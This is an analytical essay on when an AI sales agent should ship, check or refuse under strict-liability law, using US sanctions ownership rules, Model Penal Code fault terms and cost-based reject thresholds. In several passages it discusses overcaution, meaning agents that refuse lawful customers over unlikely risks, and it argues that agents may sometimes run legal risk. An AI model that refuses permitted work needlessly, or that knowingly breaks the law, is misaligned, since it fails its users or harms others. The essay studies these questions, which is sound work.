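# When an AI agent should act, check or refuse under laws that require no guilty mind

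## Offences, guilty minds and AI agents that follow the law

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through a computer on someone's behalf. It may answer customers, sign up suppliers, send payments or book freight, and any of these acts can break a law. Some legal scholars therefore propose that developers build agents to refuse illegal acts, even when the person instructing them wants those acts done. This is fairly easy to apply when the agent knows the facts, but harder under laws that make a person liable whenever a prohibited thing happens, whatever that person knew or believed. Under such a law, an agent that acts on a reasonable but mistaken view of the facts puts its user in breach. The agent therefore needs a rule for how much doubt about a fact it can tolerate and how much effort to spend reducing that doubt before it acts.

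Very little published work addresses that choice directly. Most of the ideas needed to analyse it come from decision theory and from criminal law, which has precise terms for what people know and suspect.

### A sale of pumps

Suppose a US manufacturer uses an AI sales agent, and a manager tells the agent to ship industrial pumps to a company abroad. The buyer's name is not on any sanctions list, but the agent does not know for certain who owns the buyer.

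Ownership matters because it can bring a company under US sanctions. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of "blocked persons", the people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not do business, but the list leaves many of them out. Under the 50 Percent Rule, which OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) restates, a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, even if it appears on no list. The legal authority behind a particular sanctions programme can provide otherwise.

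Under the rule, owning exactly half of the buyer is enough, so the common shorthand "majority-owned" is slightly wrong. Blocked persons' holdings are added together, even if the owners are unrelated. If one has 30 percent of the buyer and another has 25 percent, the buyer is blocked, though neither controls it alone. Indirect ownership counts too. Suppose a blocked person owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of the buyer. The buyer is blocked because the rule makes the holding company a blocked person in its own right, and it owns half of the buyer. Multiplying the two percentages gives 30 percent, which would wrongly suggest that the buyer is not blocked.

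A sale to a blocked company can be lawful if OFAC has licensed it or if it is exempt. General licences are public and cover anyone who meets their terms, while specific licences go to named applicants. In the pump case, the prohibited fact (the fact that turns an ordinary sale into a violation) is therefore that blocked persons own at least 50 percent of the buyer and no licence or exemption covers the shipment.

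That fact can be hard to establish, sometimes because someone has tried to hide it. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes blocked persons who give up property on paper but keep their interest in it. The Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each with one of his minor children as its only beneficiary. OFAC concluded that Potanin still had an interest in the foundations, and it stopped their funds from moving through US banks before the government had sanctioned the foundations themselves. The guidance has no legal force of its own, but it shows how OFAC, which enforces the rule, looks at ownership. A share register full of unfamiliar names makes it less likely that the pump buyer is blocked, but doesn't rule it out.

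### The parts of an offence

Criminal lawyers separate what happened from what was in the accused person's mind. The standard American statement of both is the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, wrote for legislatures to adopt or adapt. The Code is not itself law anywhere, but its provisions on the guilty mind, chiefly section 2.02, have influenced American criminal law more than its other provisions have, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a Rutgers law review article.

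The external part of an offence can have up to three kinds of element. Conduct is what the person does. An attendant circumstance is a fact that must exist at the time, such as that goods are stolen. A result is something the conduct causes, such as a death. Many offences have no result element, and civil prohibitions can be divided in the same way. In the pump case, the conduct is shipping and the circumstance is the buyer's ownership. The pumps don't have to harm anyone. The agent knows it is shipping something, so the only difficulty is the buyer's ownership.

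The fault element is the state of mind that an offence requires. The Code recognises four, and defines them separately for circumstances and for results:

| Fault term | As to a circumstance | As to a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The person is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists | Causing it is the person's conscious object |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it exists | The person is aware that the conduct is practically certain to cause it |
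| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it exists | The person consciously disregards such a risk that it will follow |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | The person should be aware of such a risk |

Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person saw the risk. If a human clerk in the agent's place reads a report naming a sanctioned shareholder with a large stake and ships the pumps anyway, the clerk may be reckless. A clerk who never opens the report, when any competent person would have, is at most negligent. In both cases the Code also requires a gross deviation from the standard of an ordinary law-abiding or reasonable person, judged in light of why the person acted and what they knew. The Code gives no percentage for a "substantial" risk, so a small chance of grave harm, run for no good reason, might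 qualify where a larger chance of trivial harm would not.

Under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The Code again sets no figure for "high". The rule covers someone who strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. It does not cover a clerk who has seen alarming evidence but honestly believes that the buyer is legitimate, however foolish that belief, though the clerk may still be reckless.

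The Code has default rules for the many statutes that do not spell out which state of mind they require. If a statute does not specify a state of mind for an element, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, not just negligence. If a statute names one state of mind without tying it to a particular element, that state of mind applies to all the material elements unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. Proof of a more serious state of mind satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so a defendant cannot escape a charge of recklessness by showing that the act was deliberate.

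### Liability without fault

Strict liability is liability that requires no fault as to at least one prohibited fact, though it may require fault as to others. For example, a law may require that a person meant to ship a package, but not that they knew what was inside.

The Code allows what it calls absolute liability only within limits. For an offence defined in some other statute, it must be plain that the legislature meant to dispense with fault. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal teaching texts, reprints two further limits. A conviction based on absolute liability counts only as a "violation", the Code's lowest grade of offence, and prosecutors who want more must prove at least negligence. Where the offence involves causing a result, that result must have been a probable consequence of what the person did. This last limit makes probability relevant to an offence that has no fault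 element, but it covers only results, so it would not help a seller who was wrong about a circumstance such as ownership.

US food and drug law is the standard criminal example, and Congress went further there than the Code would. Shipping an adulterated or misbranded drug across state lines is a misdemeanour even if the shipper didn't know that anything was wrong with it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of the president of a company that had bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. It reasoned that Congress preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least inform themselves rather than on a helpless public. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court reinstated the conviction of the president of a national grocery chain, who had left sanitation to subordinates. He was fined $50 on each of five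 counts after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse.

The civil example applies to the pumps. OFAC may impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, in many cases even on a US person who neither knew nor had reason to know that the transaction was prohibited. A seller who did everything a careful exporter would do can therefore still be in violation if the ownership turns out to make the sale prohibited. OFAC has discretion over how to respond and can decide to take no action, but the violation has still occurred.

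To establish criminal liability for the same shipment, US prosecutors typically have to prove a wilful or knowing violation, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners. An honest sale to a secretly blocked buyer would therefore normally be a civil violation but not a crime. Whether sanctions law is strict thus depends on the kind of liability and the fact in question.

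### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

If the manufacturer's clerk believes that a retired engineer owns the buyer, when the engineer is a front for a blocked person, the clerk has made a mistake of fact. If the clerk knows who owns the buyer but thinks the rule covers only companies on the published list, the clerk has made a mistake of law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, either kind of mistake is a defence if it negates the state of mind that the offence requires. In practice this mostly helps people who were wrong about facts, because offences rarely require anyone to know that the conduct is illegal. The Code also allows a mistake of law as a defence in a few narrow cases, such as when a person reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong. Where liability is strict as to ownership, the clerk's mistake of fact is no defence either, because the offence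 requires no state of mind about ownership.

The two kinds of mistake correspond to two kinds of uncertainty an agent may have before it acts. Factual uncertainty is about what is the case, such as who owns the buyer. Legal uncertainty is about what the law requires, such as whether a holding through a trust counts as ownership, or whether the offence has a fault element at all. An agent can have a great deal of one and none of the other. Ownership records reduce only factual uncertainty, so an agent unsure of the law would need legal research or a lawyer.

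### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for agents that refuse illegal acts. It starts from a loyal agent, which consistently acts for the benefit of its principal (the person it works for) and follows that person's instructions. A loyal agent might weigh the consequences of breaking the law like any others, and break it whenever doing so served its principal. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen". A law-following AI is loyal only within the law. It refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

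They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they give core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law more weight than specialised rules. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest where the agents exercise government power, and they are unsure when the law should require them elsewhere. A private export sale is therefore far from their main concern, although a manufacturer might want a law-following sales agent for its own protection, even if no statute required one.

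It is also unclear what it means for an AI agent to break the law. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law today places duties on persons, and that AI agents are not persons, so they currently have no legal duties to breach. One remedy, which O'Keefe favours, is to impose real duties on agents without giving them rights. The other is to call an agent's act illegal whenever a human who did the same thing would have acted illegally.

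The pump case can be analysed without answering that question. US sanctions bind US companies, including the manufacturer. If its agent ships to a blocked buyer, the natural reading is that the manufacturer has used software to deal with a blocked person, and that OFAC would treat the manufacturer as responsible. This is an inference from whom the rules cover, since none of these sources reports a ruling about an AI agent. In some other areas of law, the deployer's liability is less direct. Employers are liable for their employees' torts, but, as O'Keefe notes, that doctrine requires a tort by the employee, and an agent without legal duties cannot strictly commit one. Still, under present law, if anyone has committed a violation, it will usually be the deployer, and "the agent broke the law" is shorthand for that. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways of attributing knowledge or intent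 to an AI system, but a civil sanctions case needs none of them, because liability is strict and does not depend on anyone's knowledge.

Under O'Keefe and colleagues' working definition, a law-following agent refrains from acts that it believes would violate a law it has to follow. They leave open whether it may sometimes run a legal risk and how it should judge whether an act is likely to be illegal. On the second question, they consider two options. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, or it could predict how a court would rule. Both options address uncertainty about the law, but an agent can also be uncertain about the facts. The sales agent may have read the 50 Percent Rule correctly, and predicted correctly how any court would interpret it, and still not know who owns the buyer.

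## Why believing an act illegal is the wrong test when no fault is required

O'Keefe and colleagues' working definition suggests that an agent should refuse an act when it believes the act is illegal. This rule suits offences that require knowledge, but it fails under strict liability because an agent can then break the law repeatedly without ever believing it is doing so. The arithmetic that shows this follows from the definitions of the fault terms, not from the literature on law-following AI.

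### The probability of a violation

Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the prohibited fact. In the pump case, p is the probability that blocked persons own at least half of the buyer and that no licence or exemption covers the shipment. Suppose the agent has read the company register and puts p at 5 percent.

If the offence requires knowledge, the probability that shipping violates the law is zero, because either the buyer is not blocked or the agent, which put the chance of that at only 5 percent, did not know the buyer was blocked. If the offence is strict, shipping breaks the law whenever the buyer is blocked, whatever the agent knew, so the probability of a violation is p, or 5 percent.

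Both results come from one formula:

probability of violation = p × F

Here F is 1 if the agent's state of mind satisfies the fault element and 0 if it does not. The agent runs the whole risk p when F is 1, but when F is 0 the truth about the buyer has no legal effect. Strict liability requires no fault, so F is always 1.

The next table applies the formula to each fault term in the *Model Penal Code*, treating the agent as if it were a human clerk.

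| What the offence requires as to the prohibited fact | p = 5% | p = 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | 0, or 5% if the clerk hopes the buyer is blocked | 0, or 40% with the same hope |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| Recklessness | Probably 0, but 5% if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable | Probably 40%, but 0 if a good reason justifies the risk |
| Negligence | As for recklessness | As for recklessness |
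| No fault (strict liability) | 5% | 40% |

Some of these entries are judgements. The Code sets no figure for the "high probability" that counts as knowledge, but it would be odd to call 40 percent high when the fact is more likely false than true. Hope matters in the purpose row because the Code counts it as purpose. Recklessness and negligence have the same entries here because the clerk is aware of p. The entries would differ if the clerk's own estimate were too low. A clerk who skipped the shareholder report might put p at 5 percent when a competent reader would put it at 40. That clerk is at most negligent, and will also underestimate the chance of breaking the law.

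The gap between a knowledge requirement and strict liability is widest when the agent is quite unsure whether an act is prohibited. An agent that is 40 percent confident the act is prohibited has no risk of a violation under a knowledge requirement, but a very large risk under strict liability. At 99 percent the gap almost disappears, because the agent then knows.

The belief-based rule works for knowledge offences because an agent commits one only if it knows the prohibited fact. An agent that knows the fact and understands the law will believe that the act is illegal, and will refuse. The rule can still fail if the agent misreads the law, but not because the agent is unsure about the buyer.

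Sanctions law imposes strict civil liability and also creates crimes that require fault, so a single shipment can fall under both kinds of law. Shipping the pumps at p = 10 percent carries a 10 percent chance of a civil violation and almost no chance of a crime.

### Adding doubt about the law

An agent may also not know whether an offence is strict. Suppose it reads an unfamiliar export statute and gives a 30 percent chance that the offence is strict and a 70 percent chance that it requires knowledge. It puts p at 10 percent. The probability of a violation is an average over the two readings:

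(0.30 × 10%) + (0.70 × 0%) = 3%

The sum assumes that the two uncertainties are independent. This is usually reasonable, because how a court would read the statute doesn't affect who owns this buyer.

The probability of a violation depends heavily on what the statute requires if it does not impose strict liability. If it requires recklessness, and a 10 percent risk is substantial and unjustifiable, the shipment would be a violation under either reading whenever the buyer was blocked, so the probability would be 10 percent, not 3. In a state that has adopted the Code's default of recklessness, an agent reading a statute that names no state of mind should therefore be slow to assume that the alternative to strict liability is knowledge.

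### The argument, premise by premise

The case against the belief-based rule has four premises:

1. Under strict liability, an act breaks the law whenever the prohibited fact obtains, whatever the agent believed.
2. An agent can give the prohibited fact a substantial probability without believing that it obtains.
3. The belief-based rule lets an agent go ahead with any act that it does not believe to be illegal.
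4. An agent designed to follow the law should not simply go ahead when it sees a substantial probability that the act will break the law.

It follows that under strict liability the rule lets an agent go ahead in cases where it should not.

The statement about strict liability is almost a definition, but it holds only for the facts on which the law requires no fault. The Code's limit on improbable results is an exception, but it does not apply to ownership.

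An agent can give something a 40 percent chance without believing it, in the ordinary sense of the word. To believe something is to think it at least more likely than not, and usually much more likely. Someone who gives a 40 percent chance of rain does not believe that it will rain. If even a 2 percent suspicion counted as a belief, the rule would have agents refuse most foreign orders, because few buyers are certain to be legitimate.

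A defender of O'Keefe and colleagues could fairly object to the third premise. Their definition covers what a law-following agent refuses, which does not imply that everything else is permitted. Elsewhere they write that such an agent must be able to tell whether an act "runs an undue risk of violating the law". Their definition leaves the question of legal risk open, but they say in their introduction that agents should be permitted some legal risk and should sometimes be able to take an action they judge may be illegal. A limit on undue risk is in effect a probability test, though O'Keefe and colleagues do not say how much risk is undue. The argument therefore counts more against the belief-based rule used on its own, as a developer might implement it from the definition, than against their whole position.

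The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because someone could hold that following the law is a matter of attitude, and that a person who breaks a law only by accident still respects it. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's "internal point of view", from which people accept rules and guide their conduct by them. But that attitude seems to support the premise. The sanctions rule prohibits dealing with blocked persons, whether or not the seller believes they are blocked. An agent guided by that rule has to care whether the buyer is in fact blocked, and a 40 percent chance that the buyer is blocked gives it a reason to hesitate.

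The argument supports a factual threshold, a probability of the prohibited fact above which the agent may not simply go ahead, but it does not determine where that threshold lies. Nor does the premise imply that an agent should run no risk at all, since the manufacturer would then have to stop exporting.

### What can be said for the rule

The belief-based rule is simple enough for a manager to understand, and the agent needs no numbers to apply it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that clear rules are generally predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. The belief-based rule has these advantages only in part. An investigator who finds that the pumps went to a blocked company can't easily tell whether the agent broke the rule, because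 that depends on what the agent believed at the time.

The rule also limits needless refusals. If its estimates are accurate, an agent that refuses every buyer it rates as 5 percent likely to be blocked turns away nineteen lawful customers for each blocked one. At 40 percent, it turns away only three for every two. Askell and colleagues warn against refusing reasonable requests because of possible but highly unlikely harms, and they do not regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe. This is a strong reason against a very low threshold but a weaker reason for using belief as the test, because a developer can set a factual threshold at any level, and an agent in doubt can often ask for the shareholder register instead of refusing.

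The best argument for the rule is that it matches how people assign blame. In *The Phantom Agent*, an article on machine intention and legal responsibility, Gervais and Nay describe intent in criminal law as a tool for allocating blame, which separates deliberate wrongdoing from accidental harm and helps courts match the sanction to the wrong. They cite *Morissette v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court rejected strict liability for theft of government property. On this view, an agent that refuses what it believes to be illegal refuses exactly when people would condemn a human for going ahead. If it ships despite a 5 percent chance that the shipment is illegal, and the shipment turns out to be illegal, it has made an honest mistake.

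But a legislature that creates strict liability has chosen to separate liability from blame, and the Supreme Court accepted that choice in *Dotterweich*, the drug-shipping case. An agent that considers only blame puts back the fault element that the legislature left out, and the manufacturer still faces the penalty. Belief is also an imperfect guide to blame, because people are blamed for taking bad risks as well as for knowingly breaking the law. Many people would blame a clerk who saw a 40 percent chance that the buyer was blocked and shipped without checking again, even though the clerk did not believe the sale was illegal.

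### Whether a graded belief gives the same answer

Someone might reply that belief comes in degrees. An agent can be 10 percent confident that a shipment is illegal, and under strict liability that figure equals p. Refusing when the probability of illegality exceeds some limit would then be the same as refusing when p exceeds that limit, and the argument would count only against treating belief as yes-or-no.

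This is largely right. If the law is settled and strict, and the agent has counted licences and exceptions as part of the prohibited fact, the two rules always give the same answer. A developer can write the rule in terms of beliefs, provided that each belief is stated as a probability.

The rules give different answers when the agent is unsure of the law. In the example of the unfamiliar statute, the probability of the prohibited fact, p, was 10 percent and the probability of a violation was 3 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, an agent that compares the probability of a violation with the limit ships, while one that compares p with it stops. If the only aim is to avoid breaking the law, 3 percent is the relevant number. If the agent should also avoid what the law exists to prevent, 10 percent matters more, because a blocked person gets the pumps however a court reads the fault element.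 The difference is greatest for an offence that certainly requires knowledge. At p = 40 percent the probability of a violation is still zero, so an agent that considers nothing else ships. Its ignorance protects it unless it deliberately avoided finding out.

Licences can also make the rules give different results. Suppose the agent sees a 40 percent chance that blocked persons own half the buyer and, if they do, a 75 percent chance that a general licence covers the sale. The prohibited fact includes the absence of a licence, so p is 40% × 25%, or 10 percent. A carelessly designed agent might track only ownership and use 40 percent. An agent with a graded belief about illegality is less likely to make that mistake, since a licensed sale is plainly legal, but the factual rule does equally well once the developer has defined the fact properly. Licences also mix the two kinds of uncertainty,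 because the agent may know exactly what it is selling and still be unsure whether the licence's terms cover it.

An auditor can test an agent's factual estimates by investigating a sample of the buyers it rated about 10 percent likely to be blocked and checking whether about one in ten was. Estimates of illegality are much harder to test this way because they also depend on legal questions that a court or regulator may never decide. A single figure for illegality can also hide the agent's reasons. A 3 percent chance that a shipment breaks the law might come from a 3 percent chance that the buyer is blocked, under a law that is certainly strict. It might also come from a 40 percent chance that the buyer is blocked and a 7.5 percent chance that the law is strict, if the law otherwise requires knowledge. A compliance officer would want to hear about the second shipment. If the agent records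 both probabilities, an investigator can correct its view of the buyer and a lawyer can correct its view of the law.

### Offences that require a state of mind

So far we have compared the agent to a clerk who knows or doesn't know things, but whether an AI system has mental states at all is controversial. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that agents' behaviour will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. He points to recent California and New York statutes on advanced AI, which refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. But a person who takes someone else's suitcase by honest mistake is not ordinarily a thief, so anyone applying this comparison with a human has to decide what the imagined human believed.

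O'Keefe and colleagues offer several ways to fill that gap, and they are not confident that any one of them is best.

One approach is to infer an AI system's state of mind from evidence, as courts already do with people. A court might treat the system as knowing any information someone gave it during the task, and treat instructions from the user and the developer as evidence of intent. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a written statement that an act will have a certain result would be good evidence that the model knew it. Research on models' internal workings may eventually provide another kind of evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could weigh all of this together, much as the scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for deciding what a corporation intended.

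They also suggest that for many purposes it may be enough to look at the prohibited act. Their example is the misdemeanour of knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. Even if an AI agent can have neither mental state, it can still make such a statement. It would follow this law if it never did so when trying to obtain someone else's property.

A further proposal adds a test of foresight, under which an agent would commit the offence if it did the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harmful consequence. The law could mark this offence's name with an asterisk to distinguish it from the one that applies to humans. Legislators could also write a separate criminal code for AI agents that drops some mental elements or replaces them with objective ones.

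The proposals give different results in a hard case. Suppose a statute makes it a crime to knowingly ship goods to a blocked company. The agent's file shows that one blocked person owns 30 percent of the pump buyer and an unidentified holder owns another 25 percent. The agent writes in its reasoning that this holder may be blocked too, puts the probability at 40 percent, and ships. The holder turns out to be blocked. A court that infers the agent's state of mind would find that it was aware of a risk, which might support recklessness but hardly knowledge, so there is no offence. If only the act matters, the agent has committed the offence. Under a reasonable-person test there is no offence, because a reasonable person who saw a 40 percent chance would probably not have expected the buyer to be blocked.

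A test that considers only the act depends entirely on the facts. It treats every offence as a strict-liability offence for the agent, so the probability of a violation is always p. A developer who adopted it would need a factual threshold for fraud and theft as well as for sanctions, because an agent that makes many statements cannot be certain that all of them are true.

The reasonable-person test is also factual, since it depends on the evidence and disregards what the agent believed. But expecting a consequence seems to mean thinking it more than 50 percent likely. That threshold is more lenient than negligence, which can cover much smaller risks. The wording also refers to consequences, so someone would have to extend it to circumstances such as ownership.

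Inferring the state of mind keeps the fault element and changes only how it is proved in court. The suggestion that an agent knows whatever it has been given is closer to a factual test. If page 212 of the buyer's file names the blocked owners, the agent "knows" who they are even if it overlooked the page and put p at 5 percent. This helps little when the file contains only hints, because an agent can know that a holder is unidentified without knowing that the holder is blocked.

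### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers already give their models written guidance about illegal acts. Anthropic's constitution (Askell and colleagues, January 2026 version) contains several legal limits with different triggers. Its firmest provisions are "hard constraints", a short list of things Claude should never do, which includes helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties but not selling pumps to a sanctioned company. The constitution says these constraints apply mainly when Claude acts knowingly and intentionally, or thinks it "quite likely" that an act falls into a forbidden category. It accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a disaster such as a pandemic without violating a constraint, which amounts to rejecting strict liability for the most serious acts on the list.

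Other passages are closer to everyday law. Claude should generally follow reasonable instructions from the business that deploys it, as an employee would, unless they involve a serious ethical violation such as behaving illegally. That exception doesn't mention knowledge or probability. Claude should also never facilitate "clearly illegal actions against users", such as unlawful discrimination or data collection. The word "clearly" seems to exclude cases where the law or the facts are in doubt.

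For most decisions, Askell and colleagues have Claude weigh costs and benefits, including how likely and how severe any harm would be. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others, while others are acceptable even if most users intend harm. This test depends on how likely harm is, and the threshold for refusing is lower when the harm would be worse. It applies easily to the pumps, where Claude can ask how many of 1,000 similar orders would come from blocked companies.

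Another passage fits strict liability less well. Askell and colleagues write that Claude behaves reasonably if it does its best on a sensible interpretation of the information it has, even if that information later proves false. That is a fair standard for judging Claude's conduct, but an act that meets it can still be a civil sanctions violation.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Under the early-2025 version that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, models must comply with applicable laws and "must not engage in illegal activity", which includes directly taking illegal actions. This clause does not depend on what the model knows or how likely the act is to be illegal. Read literally, it resembles strict liability, because if the shipment was illegal, the model broke the clause whatever it believed. That gives a reviewer a clear standard afterwards, but it does not help an agent that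 must decide beforehand and cannot tell whether the shipment is illegal.

OpenAI has since revised the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the new version in October 2026 and describes it as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an older one and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. That judgement covers the whole document, so the 2025 clause is better evidence of OpenAI's general approach than of the document's exact current wording. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An order from a buyer with a 10 percent chance of being blocked is such a case, since there is a good reason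 to ship and a good reason to stop.

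## How probable a prohibited fact must be before an agent stops

Whether a 10 percent chance that the pump buyer is blocked should stop the sale depends on the gain from a lawful sale and the loss from an unlawful one. Suppose for now that the agent can't learn more about the buyer, so it must either ship or refuse. Suppose too that the law is settled and strict, so the probability of the prohibited fact, p, is also the probability of a violation.

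### The break-even probability

Let B be the benefit of shipping if the sale is lawful, and L the loss from shipping if it is not. Both are measured against refusing, which counts as zero. The expected value of shipping is then

(1 − p) × B − p × L

The agent does better by shipping than by refusing when this is above zero, which is the same as

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the factual threshold. Suppose a lawful sale earns the manufacturer $4,000, while a sale to a blocked buyer would cost it $200,000 in penalties, legal fees and lost business. The manufacturer would still earn $4,000 from the prohibited sale, so its net loss, L, is $196,000. The threshold is 4,000 / 200,000, or 2 percent.

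At p = 1 percent, shipping gains $2,000 on average ($3,960 of expected benefit minus $1,960 of expected loss). At 5 percent it loses $6,000 on average, and at 10 percent it loses $16,000, so on these figures the agent should refuse the 10 percent order. The manufacturer breaks even if one buyer in fifty is blocked, because 49 lawful sales at $4,000 each cover one violation at $196,000.

Only the ratio of L to B matters:

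| L as a multiple of B | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 49 | 2% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The top row is roughly the belief-based rule, because believing something means thinking it more likely than not. A threshold of 50 percent is right only if the loss from a violation is no greater than the gain from a lawful sale, and few violations cause so small a loss.

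The formula treats a 1 percent chance of losing $196,000 the same as a certain loss of $1,960. A large exporter can reason this way, but a small firm should use a lower threshold if losing $196,000 would bankrupt it.

### The same rule in machine learning

Engineers arrived at this threshold while building classification systems. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. With c = 0.2, it must be more than 80 percent sure to answer.

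We can put the pumps on Chow's scale by measuring each outcome against a lawful sale instead of refusal. Refusing then costs B, the forgone profit, and a violation costs B + L. Dividing both by B + L makes a violation cost 1 and a refusal cost Chow's c, which is B / (B + L), or 0.02.

To apply the rule, the system only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the limit. The sales agent needn't settle whether a buyer is 0.3 or 0.7 percent likely to be blocked, because both are below the 2 percent limit. But the estimates have to be sound. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tested the idea on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. At a 2 percent limit, an error as small as mistaking a 4 percent risk for a 1 percent risk reverses the decision.

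Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, dealt with the general case in which different mistakes cause different losses. Elkan points out that it can be rational to act as if one thing were true when the opposite is more probable. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Similarly, an agent may understand the odds and still turn away a buyer who is 95 percent likely to be lawful, because of the size of the loss if the buyer is not.

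Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different starting points. The costs supplied with a well-known set of German credit data are 1 for turning away a good borrower and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. Elkan recommends measuring everything from the position before the decision. An agent that counted the $4,000 profit both as a gain from shipping and as a loss from refusing would calculate a threshold of 8,000 / 204,000, or 3.9 percent, which is nearly twice the right figure.

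### One figure for every law, a varying figure, or zero

A developer could give the agent a single threshold for all laws, say 5 percent. An auditor can check this easily, and a user can't talk the agent into a bigger risk by insisting that an order is vital. But 5 percent is right only where a violation does 19 times as much harm as a lawful act does good. If the $4,000 order might supply a weapons programme and a mistake would do $4 million of harm, the agent still ships at p = 4 percent, with an expected loss of about $156,000. If the worst outcome is a $1,000 fine for a labelling error, the agent refuses at p = 10 percent and gives up an expected gain of $3,500.

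A threshold that varies with the stakes avoids both mistakes. Elkan's card example shows how much it can vary even within one business. The bank earns 2 percent on a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. Elkan counts refusing a legitimate payment as a $20 loss, because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one as a $20 gain, because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if fraud is more than about 15 percent likely, but refuse a $10,000 payment if fraud is little more than 2 percent likely.

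A varying threshold can rise too far. In the labelling case B / (B + L) is 80 percent, so an agent that followed the formula would ship even when it was fairly sure it was breaking the law. It would be hard to call that agent law-following. One fix is to use the formula only when the probability of the prohibited fact is below 50 percent, and to have the agent refuse above that regardless of the formula. This keeps the belief-based rule as an upper limit.

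A varying threshold also requires the agent to estimate B and L, and a user who wants a shipment to go out has a reason to exaggerate B. Compliance staff could avoid this problem by sorting laws into a few classes in advance and setting a threshold for each, perhaps 2 percent for sanctions and 20 percent for labelling. The agent would then estimate only p. This is less precise, but it seems the most practical of these arrangements for an ordinary business.

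A threshold of zero would forbid almost everything, because p is almost never exactly zero. Any register can contain a forged entry. Suppose a buyer is a long-standing customer with audited accounts and p is 0.01 percent. With a zero threshold, the agent would give up $4,000 to avoid an expected loss of $19.60 from shipping. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes the design problem as a trade-off between a system's coverage, the share of cases it handles, and its performance on those cases. A zero threshold avoids errors by cutting coverage to almost nothing.

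Refusing can also break the law. Turning a customer away has some chance of breaching a contract or a discrimination statute, so an agent with a zero threshold for every law could be barred from both shipping and refusing.

The formula gives a threshold of zero only if the lawful act is worthless or the loss is infinite. If the loss is $4 billion, the threshold for a $4,000 order is about one in a million. A developer can therefore make an agent almost totally cautious about a catastrophe by assigning it a very large finite loss, without writing "never" into the rule.

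### How strictly an agent should obey

A threshold above zero means the agent will sometimes break the law. In an earlier draft, O'Keefe and colleagues stated outright that agents should be permitted some legal risk, but in the published article they are more cautious, saying only that they are "open to the possibility". Their list of unsolved problems includes when an agent should be able to take actions it predicts may be unlawful, and they think the answer is probably not "never", at least for some laws. They reason that people don't generally expect perfect compliance, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law applies, and that legal systems need some disobedience to evolve.

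The first reason extends easily to doubtful facts, though neither reason is about them. If an agent may act when it can't be sure how a court will read a statute, it should probably sometimes be allowed to act when it can't be sure who owns a company. The point about disobedience doesn't apply to doubtful facts, because accidentally shipping pumps to a blocked buyer does nothing to improve sanctions law.

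More than forty scholars discussed how strictly AI agents should follow the law at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report a concern that automatic compliance by agents would resemble perfect enforcement. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. The Institute for Law & AI, which hosted the workshop, cites a Zurich speed camera that the city scrapped after it had produced millions in fines. Automation could also give force to rules that officials rarely enforce and legislators never meant anyone to apply so aggressively. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues conclude that agents should probably not obey "perfectly", at least for many laws.

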